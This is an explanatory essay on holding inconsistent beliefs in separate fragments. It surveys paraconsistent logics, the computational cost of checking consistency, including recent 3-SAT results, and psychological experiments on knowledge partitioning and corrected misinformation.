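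His 1948 system still has explosion from the single statement "p and not p", since no consistent participant could assert it. In a second paper he added a matching conjunction, "p, and someone says q". This lets us combine all three beliefs about Princeton as "a, and someone says b, and someone says c", which reports a disagreement rather than describing an impossible town. Joining p and "not p" with this conjunction no longer yields every statement. However, Omori and Sedlár show that some natural ways of formalising a discussion in modal logic give back classical logic, including explosion.

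### The largest consistent subsets

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor (1970) let people combine premises as long as the combination stays consistent. A maximal consistent subset of someone's beliefs is a consistent set to which no other belief of theirs can be added without a contradiction. For the three beliefs about Princeton, these subsets are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}.

A statement is a weak consequence if at least one of these subsets entails it, and a strong consequence if all of them do. The weak consequences include a, b and c, the conjunction of any two of them, and also "not a", "not b" and "not c". They don't include the conjunction of a, b and c, which is impossible. None of a, b and c is a strong consequence, because for each one some subset entails its negation. But every subset entails that exactly two of the three are true, which makes this a strong consequence.

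Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, notes that the strong consequences of inconsistent premises are always consistent. The weak consequences need not be, and they include claims Lewis never believed. For example, the subset {a, b} entails that the street and the railway are not parallel. Logic alone yields three subsets, but Lewis's habits of thought produced only two of them.

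Ranking the beliefs can remove the extra subset. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, draws conclusions only from preferred maximal consistent subsets, a method he says corresponds to Gerhard Brewka's "preferred subtheories". Suppose we rank c above a and b, and add beliefs in order of rank as long as the set stays consistent. We start with c and can then add either a or b, which gives {a, c} and {b, c}, Lewis's two fragments. If we rank a highest instead, we get {a, b} and {a, c}. We can't determine which ranking to use from the three beliefs alone.

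### Counting how many parts it takes

Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings measured how inconsistent a set of beliefs is by the smallest number of consistent parts that together contain all the beliefs. Makaś (2017), in *A Certain Version of Preservationism*, calls this number the level of inconsistency. A consistent set normally has level 1. Lewis's three beliefs are inconsistent together, but they can be split into two consistent parts, such as {a, b} and {c}, so their level is 2.

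Schotch and Jennings then define a relation called forcing. A set of level n forces a statement if, however we divide the set into n consistent parts, at least one part entails the statement. Lewis's beliefs force a, b and c, since each belief must be in some part. They don't force "a and b", because we could divide them into {a, c} and {b}. But any division puts three beliefs into two parts, so at least one part must contain two of them. Every permitted split therefore yields

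(a & b) or (a & c) or (b & c).

Premises from different parts cannot be combined. With two parts, though, at least two of any three premises must fall in the same part, so those two can be combined. At level n, where there are n parts, at least two of any n + 1 premises can be combined.

Brown (2024), in a memoir of Jennings, gives one motto of the project as "Don't make things worse." Adding everything that a set of beliefs forces leaves its level unchanged, but adding its weak consequences can raise the level. In the Princeton case, the weak consequences include "a and b", "a and c" and "b and c". No two of these can be true together, so Lewis's beliefs would then have to be split into three consistent parts instead of two.

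The table compares the rules so far. The last column covers the case where Lewis also believes that the last train leaves at eleven and that it is now midnight, both of which are unrelated to the street or the railway.

| Rule | Beliefs that follow singly | What follows in combination | Does it follow that the last train has gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, some fragment | a, b, c | "a and c"; "b and c" | If one fragment contains both premises |
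| Lewis, every fragment | c | c, and exactly one of a and b | If every fragment contains both premises |
| Jaśkowski, ordinary connectives | a, b, c | No pair | No |
| Rescher and Manor, weak | a, b, c | Each of the three pairs | Yes |
| Rescher and Manor, strong | None | Exactly two of a, b and c | Yes |
| Schotch and Jennings, forcing | a, b, c | Exactly two of a, b and c | No |

Forcing loses the conclusion about the train because one permitted division puts the timetable with a and b, and the time with c. There is no reason to separate the two premises, but the definition requires a conclusion to follow under every permitted division. This makes forcing a sensible rule for someone who knows only that the information divides somehow, but someone who knows how it divides loses good inferences on subjects unrelated to the contradiction by using it.

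Cautious rules can also yield false conclusions. On Lewis's corrected view of the town, c is true and both a and b are false. Yet strong consequence and forcing, the two rules in the table that look most careful about contradiction, both yield that exactly two of his beliefs are true. They rely on the assumption that as much of the information as possible is correct, but most of it is wrong here.

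Restricting conjunction also doesn't help when a single sentence contradicts itself. If Lewis had accepted "a and b and c" as one belief, no division of his beliefs could have separated a, b and c. Forcing assigns an infinite level to any set containing such a sentence and lets everything follow from it. Rescher and Manor's rules handle this case better because they draw conclusions only from consistent subsets, which can't contain the sentence.

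### Frames of mind

The rules above start from sentences that a person accepts. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, start from the believer, whom they describe as a "society of minds" with separate clusters of belief. In their logic of local reasoning, an agent in a given state of the world has a set of frames of mind. Each frame is itself a set of possible worlds, those that the agent leaves open while in that frame. If C(s) is the agent's set of frames in state s, the truth condition for belief is

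Bφ is true in s if and only if there is a frame T in C(s) such that φ is true in every world in T.

Lewis has two frames, one consisting of the worlds where a and c are true and the other of the worlds where b and c are true. He therefore believes a, b, c, "a and c" and "b and c", which is also the result his own rule gives. He doesn't believe "a and b", because each frame contains worlds where it is false. More generally, Bp and B(not p) can both be true, but B(p and not p) never can, since a frame always contains at least one world and no contradiction is true in any world.

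In *An Evidence Logic Perspective on Schotch-Jennings Forcing*, Brunet and Payette apply a condition of the same form to evidence, under which a claim has support if at least one piece of evidence guarantees it.

Fagin and Halpern also define implicit belief, which is roughly what the agent would believe after pooling the information in all the frames. No world belongs to both of Lewis's frames, so pooling them leaves no worlds, and he implicitly believes everything, including the claim about Ohio. Pooling differs from merging because it doesn't resolve the conflict between the frames.

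A structure like this one is a mathematical model in which a person believes a, b and c but doesn't believe that Princeton is in Ohio, so the description of such a person is consistent. Inconsistent beliefs therefore don't have to lead to believing everything, at least if they are in separate frames. The proof doesn't show that anyone has frames of mind, or that Lewis had these particular ones. It would work equally well if we had given him one frame for {a, b} and another for {c}.

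Since frames are sets of possible worlds, the agent still believes every logical truth and everything that follows from any one belief, however many frames we add.

Fagin and Halpern provide decision procedures for their logics, which are step-by-step methods for testing whether a formula can be true. Vardi (1989), in *On the complexity of epistemic reasoning*, compared how hard this kind of test is under different assumptions about an agent's powers of reasoning. Under the weaker assumptions, the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Under the stronger ones, it rises to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, but perhaps not in a reasonable time. Theorists generally expect PSPACE to contain harder problems than NP. Vardi traced the increase in difficulty to the ability to combine distinct items of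 knowledge, which an agent lacks across frames of mind.

That result gives some support to the idea that keeping beliefs in fragments takes little work. But it concerns how hard it is for a theorist to check whether a description of an agent is consistent, and the agent's own task could be easier or harder.

### Letting some information through

So far, only Jaśkowski's special conditionals have let information pass between parts. Useful reasoning often has to carry a result from one part to another, as mathematicians long did in the early calculus. Leibniz's method for finding a derivative, the rate at which a quantity changes, used an infinitely small quantity dx that had to be nonzero in one step and zero in another. Brown and Priest (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, model this reasoning by dividing it into consistent chunks and allowing limited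 information to pass between them.

For the derivative of x², two chunks are enough. In the dividing chunk, dx is not zero, so we may divide by it:

((x + dx)² − x²) / dx = (2x·dx + dx²) / dx = 2x + dx.

The result, that the derivative is 2x + dx, then passes to the zero chunk, where dx = 0, so the derivative is 2x, which is correct. No step assumes both that dx is zero and that it is not.

The general procedure first adds all the classical consequences of each chunk's contents to that chunk. At each later stage, it adds to each chunk the sentences that the rules of passage allow in from the other chunks, then adds all the classical consequences again. The output is everything that one chunk, designated in advance, eventually contains. In this example, that chunk is the one where dx = 0, and one passage is enough.

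The method depends on which statements may pass into the zero chunk. If "dx is not zero" passed, the chunk would contain a contradiction and therefore every statement. The same would happen with "dx × (1/dx) = 1", which becomes 0 = 1 when dx is zero. We must also simplify the derivative before passing it on, because setting dx to zero in the unsimplified expression, ((x + dx)² − x²)/dx, gives 0/0.

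The same is true of Princeton. Norby puts a and b in one chunk and c in another. Suppose the chunk with c is the output. If only a may pass into it, the output contains the claims that the street runs east–west and that the railway doesn't run north–south. If only b may pass, it contains the claims that the railway runs north–south and that the street doesn't run east–west. If both may pass, it contains every sentence. The beliefs and the division are the same in all three cases.

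Brown and Priest prove results about when this kind of reasoning keeps each chunk consistent. These results can rule out the rule that lets both a and b through, but they can't be used to choose between the other two rules, which keep the chunks consistent but lead to false conclusions about the town.

Someone outside the logic, then, has to decide what information passes between the parts. For the calculus, a theorist who already knows that the derivative of x² is 2x can adjust the rules until they give this answer. Physicists who worked with inconsistent theories could similarly check their results against experiments. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons orbit without giving off energy, yet the model relied on Maxwell's equations, which imply that orbiting electrons must give off energy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody inferred every possible claim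 about electrons from this contradiction.

Benham, Mortensen and Priest apply the method to the delta function, which the physicist Paul Dirac used in quantum theory before it had a consistent foundation. Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions supplied one 30 years later, but it is considerably more complex. Isolating a contradiction can therefore be more practical than removing it, at least where results are easy to check. Lewis had no such check while he sat on the train, and could have kept pointing the wrong way for years.

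Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer, in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, find conceptual and technical faults in Brown and Priest's treatment of the calculus. They propose instead an adaptive logic, in which people can draw a conclusion by assuming that nothing is inconsistent but must withdraw it if a contradiction turns up. Passage between chunks then becomes provisional too, so b could enter the street fragment but would have to be removed once it conflicted with a and c.

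This needs less foresight than a fixed list of permitted passages, but sending b back favours whatever was already in the fragment. Someone also has to look for the conflict, and no general procedure can detect every contradiction in logics rich enough to express mathematics. To find out whether b may stay, a reasoner has to do some of the consistency checking that separate fragments were supposed to make unnecessary.

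## How much checking separate fragments save

Checking whether b may stay in the street fragment takes only a little consistency checking. The hope is that people with fragmented beliefs never need more than that, which would make checking tractable. In computer science, a problem is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, so that doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight. A problem whose time doubles with every added item is not tractable.

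The simplest complete check of consistency is a truth table. It has a row for every combination of true and false among the basic statements in a person's beliefs, and the beliefs are consistent if all of them are true in at least one row. Suppose someone believes that Ann or Ben is at home, that if Ann is at home then so is Ben, and that Ben is out. The basic statements are that Ann is at home and that Ben is at home, so the table has four rows. At least one of the three beliefs is false in each row, so the beliefs are inconsistent. Each additional basic statement doubles the number of rows, so n statements need 2ⁿ rows.

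Cherniak gives a famous illustration of this growth in *Minimal Rationality*. He imagines a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and lets it run for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. It still could not finish the table for a belief system of only 138 logically independent statements. The arithmetic is right. Light crosses 10⁻¹⁵ metres in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and 20 billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer checks about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows, while the table has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. With today's estimate of 13.8 billion years, 137 statements would be too many.

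### Sixty statements

A truth table for sixty independent statements has 2⁶⁰ rows, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take more than 36 years. If the statements fall into six fragments of ten, each fragment's table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and the same computer would check all 6,144 rows in about six millionths of a second.

The saving holds for much larger bodies of belief if the fragments stay small. A million statements in fragments of ten need 100,000 tables and about 102 million rows, and doubling the number of statements only doubles the work. Checking each fragment separately is therefore tractable in the strict sense. But if the number of fragments stayed at six while the number of beliefs grew, each table would grow exponentially, just as the single table did.

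### Faster methods than the truth table

These figures exaggerate what fragments save, because nobody has to use a truth table. The standard form of the problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether any combination of true and false makes a formula true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins up to three statements or their negations with "or", as in "A or not B or C". Any set of beliefs that uses only "and", "or", "not" and "if" translates into this form, although the translation may add statements.

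By August 2026, the best general method took only about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. Ignoring the factors this formula leaves out, that is about 9.5 million steps for 60 statements and fewer than a hundred for six fragments of ten statements each. Dividing the beliefs still reduces the work, but by a factor of about 100,000 instead of nearly 190 trillion.

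In October 2026, AI systems found methods that are faster still in principle. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of statements. OpenAI announced a similar result the same month. These results refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave a shorter, elementary proof, which Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

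The new methods don't help anyone check beliefs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, in which the program guesses values, follows their consequences and, on reaching a contradiction, records a clause that rules out the combination that caused it. These solvers typically settle a problem with 60 statements in a fraction of a second. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat this method.

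3-SAT also remains NP-complete, so a tractable method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Fortnow's earlier post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), points out that the October result gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Cherniak's count therefore illustrates how much work one method takes and is not a lower bound on the work needed to stay consistent. Checking consistency may still be intractable in the worst cases, but a person's actual beliefs may be much easier to check.

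### Contradictions that no fragment contains

Six small tables are a complete check of all 60 statements only if the fragments share no statements and no belief connects them. In that case, we can join one successful row from each small table into a successful row of the large one. But fragments this separate could not contradict one another, whereas Lewis's could, because both were about the same street and railway.

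If statements in different fragments can contradict one another, the fragments also have to be checked together. Six fragments form 15 pairs of 20 statements each, so checking every pair takes 15 × 2²⁰, or about 15.7 million, truth-table rows. Checking every group of three fragments takes 20 × 2³⁰, or about 21.5 billion.

Checking beliefs in pairs is no better, because it would miss the contradiction in Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, any two of which are consistent. Only a check of triples would catch a contradiction like that, and 60 beliefs contain 34,220 triples, compared with 1,770 pairs. Small fragments leave most of these pairs and triples untested. The table assumes 60 beliefs in fragments of equal size, with as many basic statements as beliefs.

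| Division | Truth-table rows | Pairs of beliefs within one fragment | Triples within one fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body of 60 | About 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 1,770 (100%) | 34,220 (100%) |
| Two of 30 | About 2.1 billion | 870 (49%) | 8,120 (24%) |
| Six of 10 | 6,144 | 270 (15%) | 720 (2%) |
| Twelve of 5 | 384 | 120 (7%) | 120 (0.4%) |

If contradictions were spread at random among triples of beliefs, checking each of six fragments separately would catch about one in fifty. Someone who groups beliefs by subject should do better, since beliefs on the same subject are more likely to conflict.

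Checking every triple isn't always enough either. Suppose someone believes that her keys are in one of 59 places in the house, and also believes of each place that they are not there. Her 60 beliefs can't all be true, but any 59 of them can, so checking smaller groups would not reveal the inconsistency.

Human memory makes a review of this kind hopeless. Cherniak distinguishes long-term memory, where beliefs mostly lie inactive, from short-term memory, which holds about six items and is the only place where a person can compare beliefs or draw conclusions from them. Sixty beliefs form about 50 million groups of six, so reviewing every group at one per second would take 19 months without sleep.

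### When local checks are enough

A checker can still find Lewis's contradiction easily by taking one belief at a time, as long as it keeps the results. Lewis believed that the street was within 20 degrees of east–west and that the railway was within 20 degrees of the street, so the railway must be within 40 degrees of east–west. But he also believed that the railway was within 20 degrees of north–south, which puts it at least 70 degrees from east–west, so no possible direction is left for it. Testing the beliefs in pairs misses this because the tester never carries what one pair rules out over to the next.

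Suppose each belief concerns at most two unknowns, and draw a dot for each unknown and a line between any two that a belief connects. This method works whenever the lines form a tree, meaning they contain no loops. Start at the outermost dots and work inwards, crossing out any value at the next dot that fits none of the values left at an outer neighbour. If a value survives at the last dot, the beliefs are consistent, because you can work back outwards and always find a matching value at the next dot. For 60 true-or-false statements in a tree, this means checking four combinations on each of 59 lines, or 236 in all.

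Loops remove the guarantee. Suppose three colleagues each work on either Monday or Tuesday, and someone believes that no two of them work on the same day. Checking the colleagues in pairs rules out no days, because whichever day one works, the other could work on the other day. But all three can't work on different days when there are only two. The remedy is to break the loop by fixing one colleague's day, trying Monday and Tuesday in turn.

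The same remedy works for beliefs that nearly form a tree. If removing six of the 60 statements leaves a tree, there are 64 ways to assign true or false to those six, and each needs at most 875 comparisons, for a total of at most 56,000. The total doubles with each extra statement removed, so beliefs with many interconnections again take many comparisons to check.

Fragments can overlap in the same orderly way. Suppose six statements belong to all six fragments and each fragment has nine more of its own, for 60 in total, as before. Each table now has 2¹⁵ rows, so the six tables have 196,608 rows in all, 32 times as many as before. For each fragment, we can list which of the 64 combinations of truth values for the shared statements appear in a successful row. The whole body of belief is consistent if at least one combination is on all six lists, and inconsistent otherwise.

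This weakens the case for fragments as an easier alternative to global consistency. Where a person's beliefs connect in such a simple way, comparing the lists establishes global consistency with little extra computation, so there is no need to tolerate contradictions between fragments. Where the beliefs form many loops, checking the fragments separately still takes little computation, but only because it leaves some contradictions undiscovered. Logics that keep inconsistent information in separate parts limit what follows from such contradictions but don't detect them.

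Checking takes the least work when the boundaries between compartments fall where few statements connect one side to the other. But people have other reasons for grouping beliefs. Cherniak says that two beliefs belong in the same compartment partly because the person has a use for the conclusion they jointly support, which depends on that person's goals. He makes an exception for inconsistent beliefs, which he says are always relevant to one another. Two people could have the same number of compartments, equally well sealed, and one could reason much worse because their compartments separate beliefs that should be considered together.

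Cherniak gives a historical example of a missed inference. At least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under microbiological theory. They did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

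### Finding the right fragment

All of these counts leave out the work of choosing a fragment. Cherniak's argument for dividing memory is more about this work than about consistency checking. A belief can affect what a person does only after they recall it into short-term memory, and long-term memory is too large to search completely each time. So the person has to search only the part most likely to matter, which is faster but less reliable.

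Seventeen yes-or-no questions are enough to find one of 100,000 labelled fragments, but only if you know which label the situation calls for, and situations don't come labelled. Cherniak describes a man called Smith who holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. But because he wants light, he looks under "means of illumination" rather than "means of ignition", where he would have found the warning. To choose the right category, he needed to realise that fire was a danger here, which he would have realised if he had recalled the belief he was missing.

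Thinking harder about where to look doesn't fully solve this, because deciding what to think about is itself thinking, and takes time. If every such decision needed another one before it, nobody would ever start. Cherniak argues that natural selection has made people begin some inquiries automatically, and that habit and culture prompt much of the rest. The resulting choices have to be better than chance, but can't be perfect.

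Searching a large fragment takes nearly as long as searching everything. Small fragments are quick to search, but the person is more likely to pick the wrong one. Putting small fragments inside larger ones eases this tradeoff without removing it.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo accept Cherniak's point that finding relevant memories quickly is a hard computational problem. They expect the shortcuts people use to work differently in different circumstances, so that different information is accessible in each. An access table records what information those shortcuts retrieve, but not how long they take or how often they retrieve the wrong information. For human beings, only experiments on memory can supply those figures.

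## Experiments on how people store and use conflicting beliefs

Most psychological experiments on stored beliefs bear on whether people keep their beliefs in separate fragments at all, not on how long they take to find the right fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum use these experiments to argue that people do store beliefs in fragments, against a view they call the Web, on which all of a person's beliefs form one connected network. They define fragmentation and the Web by five theses each.

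| Topic | The Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Unity: people store all their beliefs in one database | Isolation: people store beliefs in distinct data structures, each of which they can access independently |
| Revision | Quineanism: revision is sensitive to the whole set of beliefs | Locality: people normally revise one fragment at a time |
| Conflict | Consistency: when one belief changes, all the others adjust to stay consistent with it | Inconsistency: a conflict inside a fragment starts a process of revision, but a conflict between fragments need not |
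| Copies | Uniqueness: the store contains no duplicates | Redundancy: different fragments may contain copies of one belief |
| Resistance | Conservatism: the more revisions a change would require, the less likely it is | Multiple Resistance: the beliefs with the most copies resist revision most |

These theses lead to opposite predictions about contradictions and about irrelevant changes of setting, which should matter little on the Web view and a great deal on the fragmentation view. The views also differ about which beliefs people give up last. On the Web view, people should give up beliefs about logic and mathematics last, because giving one up would require endless other changes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect people to hold on longest to beliefs about themselves, such as the belief that they are good people.

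The Web combines five claims, so evidence against any one of them refutes it without showing that people have separate stores. Someone could keep every belief in one store, often fail to notice contradictions, and recall different things in different places. Evidence for separate stores must also show that what a person knows in one setting has no influence on their answers in another.

### The same fire, uphill and downhill

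Bushfires tend to spread with the wind and up slopes. If a light wind blows downhill, the slope may matter more and the fire may climb, but a strong enough wind will drive it down. Firefighters also light fires, called back-burns, in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel, and wind and slope affect these fires in the same way.

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict how simulated bushfires would spread. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope worked against each other. In a second experiment, the researchers presented physically identical fires either as back-burns or as fires to be controlled. The experts expected the back-burns to climb the slope against the wind and the fires to be controlled to run downhill with it, so one of the two predictions had to be wrong. Novices' predictions did not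 depend on the label in this way, so the effect seems to come with experience.

Firefighters light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope matters most, but most fires they have to control occur in strong winds. Each of the experts' habits therefore gives the right answer in the field conditions where they usually need it.

This test distinguishes fragments from Hoek's web of questions. Hoek's rules allow a person only one answer to the question of which way a given fire will spread, whatever the fire is called, but the experts gave two. A defender of a single body of belief could reply that the experts took the label as a clue to conditions the simulation left out, such as a wind about to strengthen. That would be a sensible use of experience and would make the two predictions consistent, but it requires the experts to have given the label more weight than the wind and slope they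 could see.

### Learning half a curve

Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002) taught a similar problem to people who were not firefighters, so that they could control what participants had learned. Participants learned how the speed of a fire on a slope depends on the strength of a downhill wind. The relation is U-shaped, because more wind first slows the fire's climb and then, once it overcomes the effect of the slope, drives the fire downhill faster and faster. The researchers labeled most examples from the falling half of the curve "back-burn" and most from the rising half "to be controlled".

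The researchers then tested people on wind speeds that went with the other label. They also tested two control groups, each taught only one half of the curve. Under each label, people who had learned the whole curve extended it much as the matching control group did. For example, under the "back-burn" label, they answered as if they had never seen the rising half.

Few other experiments meet the stricter standard for separate stores as well as this one. If context-sensitive recall explained the results, we would expect the other half of the curve to have had some influence, since the participants had just learned it and the wind speeds on the screen belonged to it.

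Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke turned the idea into a model in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004). The model's "experts" are straight-line rules, and it learns a curve by assigning different lines to different parts of it. For example, a falling line and a rising line can together cover a U-shaped curve. The model assumes that people divide their knowledge in this way whenever they face a complex task.

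### Rectangles in two colours

Experiments on sorting shapes into categories gave similar results. Yang and Lewandowsky showed people rectangles of various heights, each with a short vertical bar somewhere along its base. On a graph of height against bar position, each rectangle is a point, and two parallel diagonal lines divide the graph into three strips. Rectangles in the middle strip belonged to category A, and those in the outer strips to category B.

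During training, all the rectangles near the lower line were in one colour and all those near the upper line were in another. Colour therefore indicated which line mattered, but it did not help people guess the category, because half of each group belonged to each category. Afterwards, the researchers showed new rectangles in both colours. A rectangle far above the upper line belongs to B, but many people put it in A when it had the colour that went with the lower line, because it was above that line. They put the same rectangle in B when it had the other colour.

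*Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003) reports four categorization experiments and concludes that some people's knowledge can be completely divided by context, since the knowledge these participants showed in one context had no effect on their strategy in the other.

Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, tested whether people might have formed no rules and instead given each new rectangle the category of the most similar ones they remembered, with a shared colour counting towards similarity. A standard model of this kind, fitted to their data, could not reproduce the answers of people who had divided their knowledge. A model that learns several rules, and which rule to use in each context, could reproduce them.

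That result counts against one single-store explanation but not another. A participant could hold one consistent belief, that the lower line matters for red rectangles and the upper line for green ones. This belief was false, but it was a reasonable guess. Nothing in training contradicted it, because nobody saw a red rectangle near the upper line until the test. The firefighters' judgments are harder to defend, because the physics of fire is well understood and does not depend on who lit it. The curve experiment is an intermediate case, since a minority of its training examples appeared under the other label.

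### When people don't divide their knowledge

The same laboratory then tested the limits of the effect with four kinds of shape. Of 81 volunteers, 71 learned the task better than chance. People divided their knowledge by colour for three kinds of shape, but not for plain rectangles that varied in height and width, which they learned much faster than the others. Tilting those rectangles by 10 degrees did not make the task harder and produced no clear division. When the researchers also reversed the slope of the boundaries, the task became so hard that 8 of 21 volunteers failed to learn it, and the other 13, as a group, again divided their knowledge by colour.

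The averages concealed large differences between people. Over all these experiments, 100 participants learned well enough to analyse.

| What the participant did with new shapes | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Used a different line for each colour | 14 |
| Used one line in one colour and both lines in the other | 17 |
| Used both lines whatever the colour | 58 |
| No recognisable strategy | 11 |

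In the two earlier sets of experiments, roughly a third of participants divided their knowledge completely. *Knowledge Partitioning in Multiple Cue Probability Learning* (Little and Lewandowsky, 2006) reported a higher share in a task where the depth of shading on a figure predicted its category only probabilistically. Of the 31 people who learned the task in two experiments, 15 used opposite rules for the two colours and 16 ignored colour.

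Many people do not divide what they learn, even when an experimenter arranges the material to encourage them to. Those who divide it seem to be simplifying a hard task. Everyday life often encourages the same division. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a review, gives the example of a bear that learns to walk only on land and swim only in water, so its surroundings are a good guide to which skill it needs.

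Training can also reduce the division. Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues (1997), in *Expertise in the management of bushfires*, compared ways of teaching people to predict fires and found that visual aids helped them form a more integrated understanding of how fires behave.

### Responses that return with the setting

Bendaña and Mandelbaum begin their case with conditioning. Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell means food. A trainer then rings the bell in a second room without giving food until the dog stops salivating, a process psychologists call extinction. When the dog returns to the first room, it salivates at the bell again with no further training. Researchers call this renewal, and they have found it in people and in nearly every kind of conditioning they have examined, even after 160 extinction trials. The response can also return in the second room if enough time passes.

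Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the dog stores the association in a fragment that becomes active in the first room. Extinction changed only the fragment for the second room, so the original association survived. They explain in the same way why experimenters can reduce a person's implicit bias, but the bias returns to its old level after a short delay. In their view, the person had many copies of the association, and the training altered only one.

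Bendaña and Mandelbaum doubt that the Web can account for renewal, but the dog's experience contains no contradiction. The bell was followed by food in one room and by nothing in the other, so a dog with a single, consistent record of both facts should salivate only in the first room. They themselves describe the association as a relation between a bell, food and a context, and once the context is part of what the animal has learned, one store is enough. Renewal does refute the idea that extinction erases the original learning. It also shows that the setting affects what an animal expects, as it should if the animal has one body of belief.

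### Corrections that people remember and ignore

Contradiction is clearer in experiments on misinformation. Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people thirteen messages, one at a time, about a fictitious warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire began had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth corrected this, saying there had been none. After ten minutes on another task, participants answered questions about the fire.

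Ninety per cent of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or the cylinders. When asked why the fire had been so intense, one person answered, "The pressurized cylinders." On average, 4.9 out of ten inferences fitted the withdrawn information. Yet when asked about the correction, over 90 per cent of the people who received it at once, and everyone who received it at the end, could recall it. Some of their other answers relied on the correction.

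Anderson and Kellam (1992) found a similar pattern with beliefs that people had formed through their own reasoning. Participants reasoned about how firefighting might be connected with attitudes to risk and formed an opinion. The experimenters then showed them graphs of data that contradicted it. The participants understood and accepted the data and used them to answer general questions, but went back to their original opinion when they judged particular cases.

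Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people stored the original information in one fragment and the correction in another, and that different questions led them to use different fragments. This fits the finding that people acknowledged the correction except when explaining causes. But the experiment does not show that the two were stored separately, because a person who remembers both messages may not think of the correction while looking for a cause. Some of the answers may also have been guesses. One question asked for the "possible cause" of toxic fumes, and "burning paint" is a good answer even for someone who does not know what was in the room.

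The effect also looks much smaller in more recent work. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still has some influence after a correction, but that this influence is small on average, with a correlation of about 0.05. The 90 per cent figure includes anyone who mentioned the paint or cylinders in their answers, which is a much looser measure than the strength of the influence.

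Repetition can produce a similar conflict. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that reading the false statement that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made people more likely to judge it true later, even if they could correctly name the skirt when asked. After a single repetition, people judged about half of such known falsehoods to be true. The wording of the test determined which answer people gave, as it did for Lucille and "Gretl". The usual explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. If they failed to check the statement against what they knew, they could do this without having stored the falsehood as a belief.

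### Two guesses from one person

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them for a second, different guess, some immediately and others three weeks later. The second guesses tended to be worse than the first, but the average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess, and the improvement was larger after three weeks.

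Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that, on the Web of Belief model, a person's first guess already uses everything they know, so a second guess could only add error. They hold that the two guesses draw on different fragments, whose errors differ and partly cancel when the guesses are averaged.

A single body of belief predicts the same result if people's guesses vary at random. Suppose that someone's guesses centre on a figure 10 percentage points too high, and scatter round it with a standard deviation of 10 for the first guess and 12 for the second. The expected squared errors are:

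- first guess: 10² + 10² = 200
- second guess: 10² + 12² = 244
- average of the two: 10² + (10² + 12²)/4 = 161

The average is more accurate than either guess, even though the second guess is worse than the first and the person has neither learned nor forgotten anything about the question. This account also explains why the three-week delay helps, since people who have forgotten their first answer are less likely to stay close to it. The experiment therefore gives no reason to explain the guesses by fragments rather than by one uncertain opinion.

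### Words learned underwater

If people use a different fragment of their beliefs in each place, then returning to a place should help them recall what they learned there. The best-known evidence comes from Godden and Baddeley (1975), who had divers learn lists of spoken words on land or underwater, then recall them in either place. Recall was much better when the two places matched. According to *Reinstating verbal memories with virtual contexts*, researchers had struggled to show this effect in people in earlier experiments.

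Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, found no published replication of the experiment and attempted one. Sixteen divers heard lists of 36 words and tried to recall them four minutes later, each in all four combinations of learning and recall on land and underwater. They did not recall significantly more words when they learned and recalled them in the same place. They recalled words learned on land equally well in both places, but recalled words learned underwater better on land, the opposite of the original result. Murre had used the wrong statistical test, but reported in the *Addendum* (2022) that the proper one reinforced the conclusion.

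Differences between the two experiments could have weakened the effect. Godden and Baddeley's divers worked in cold open water at a depth of about 7 metres and completed the four conditions over four days. Murre's used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep and finished in about an hour and a half, while a television crew filmed them. Confusion between lists learned so close together may also explain the lower overall scores.

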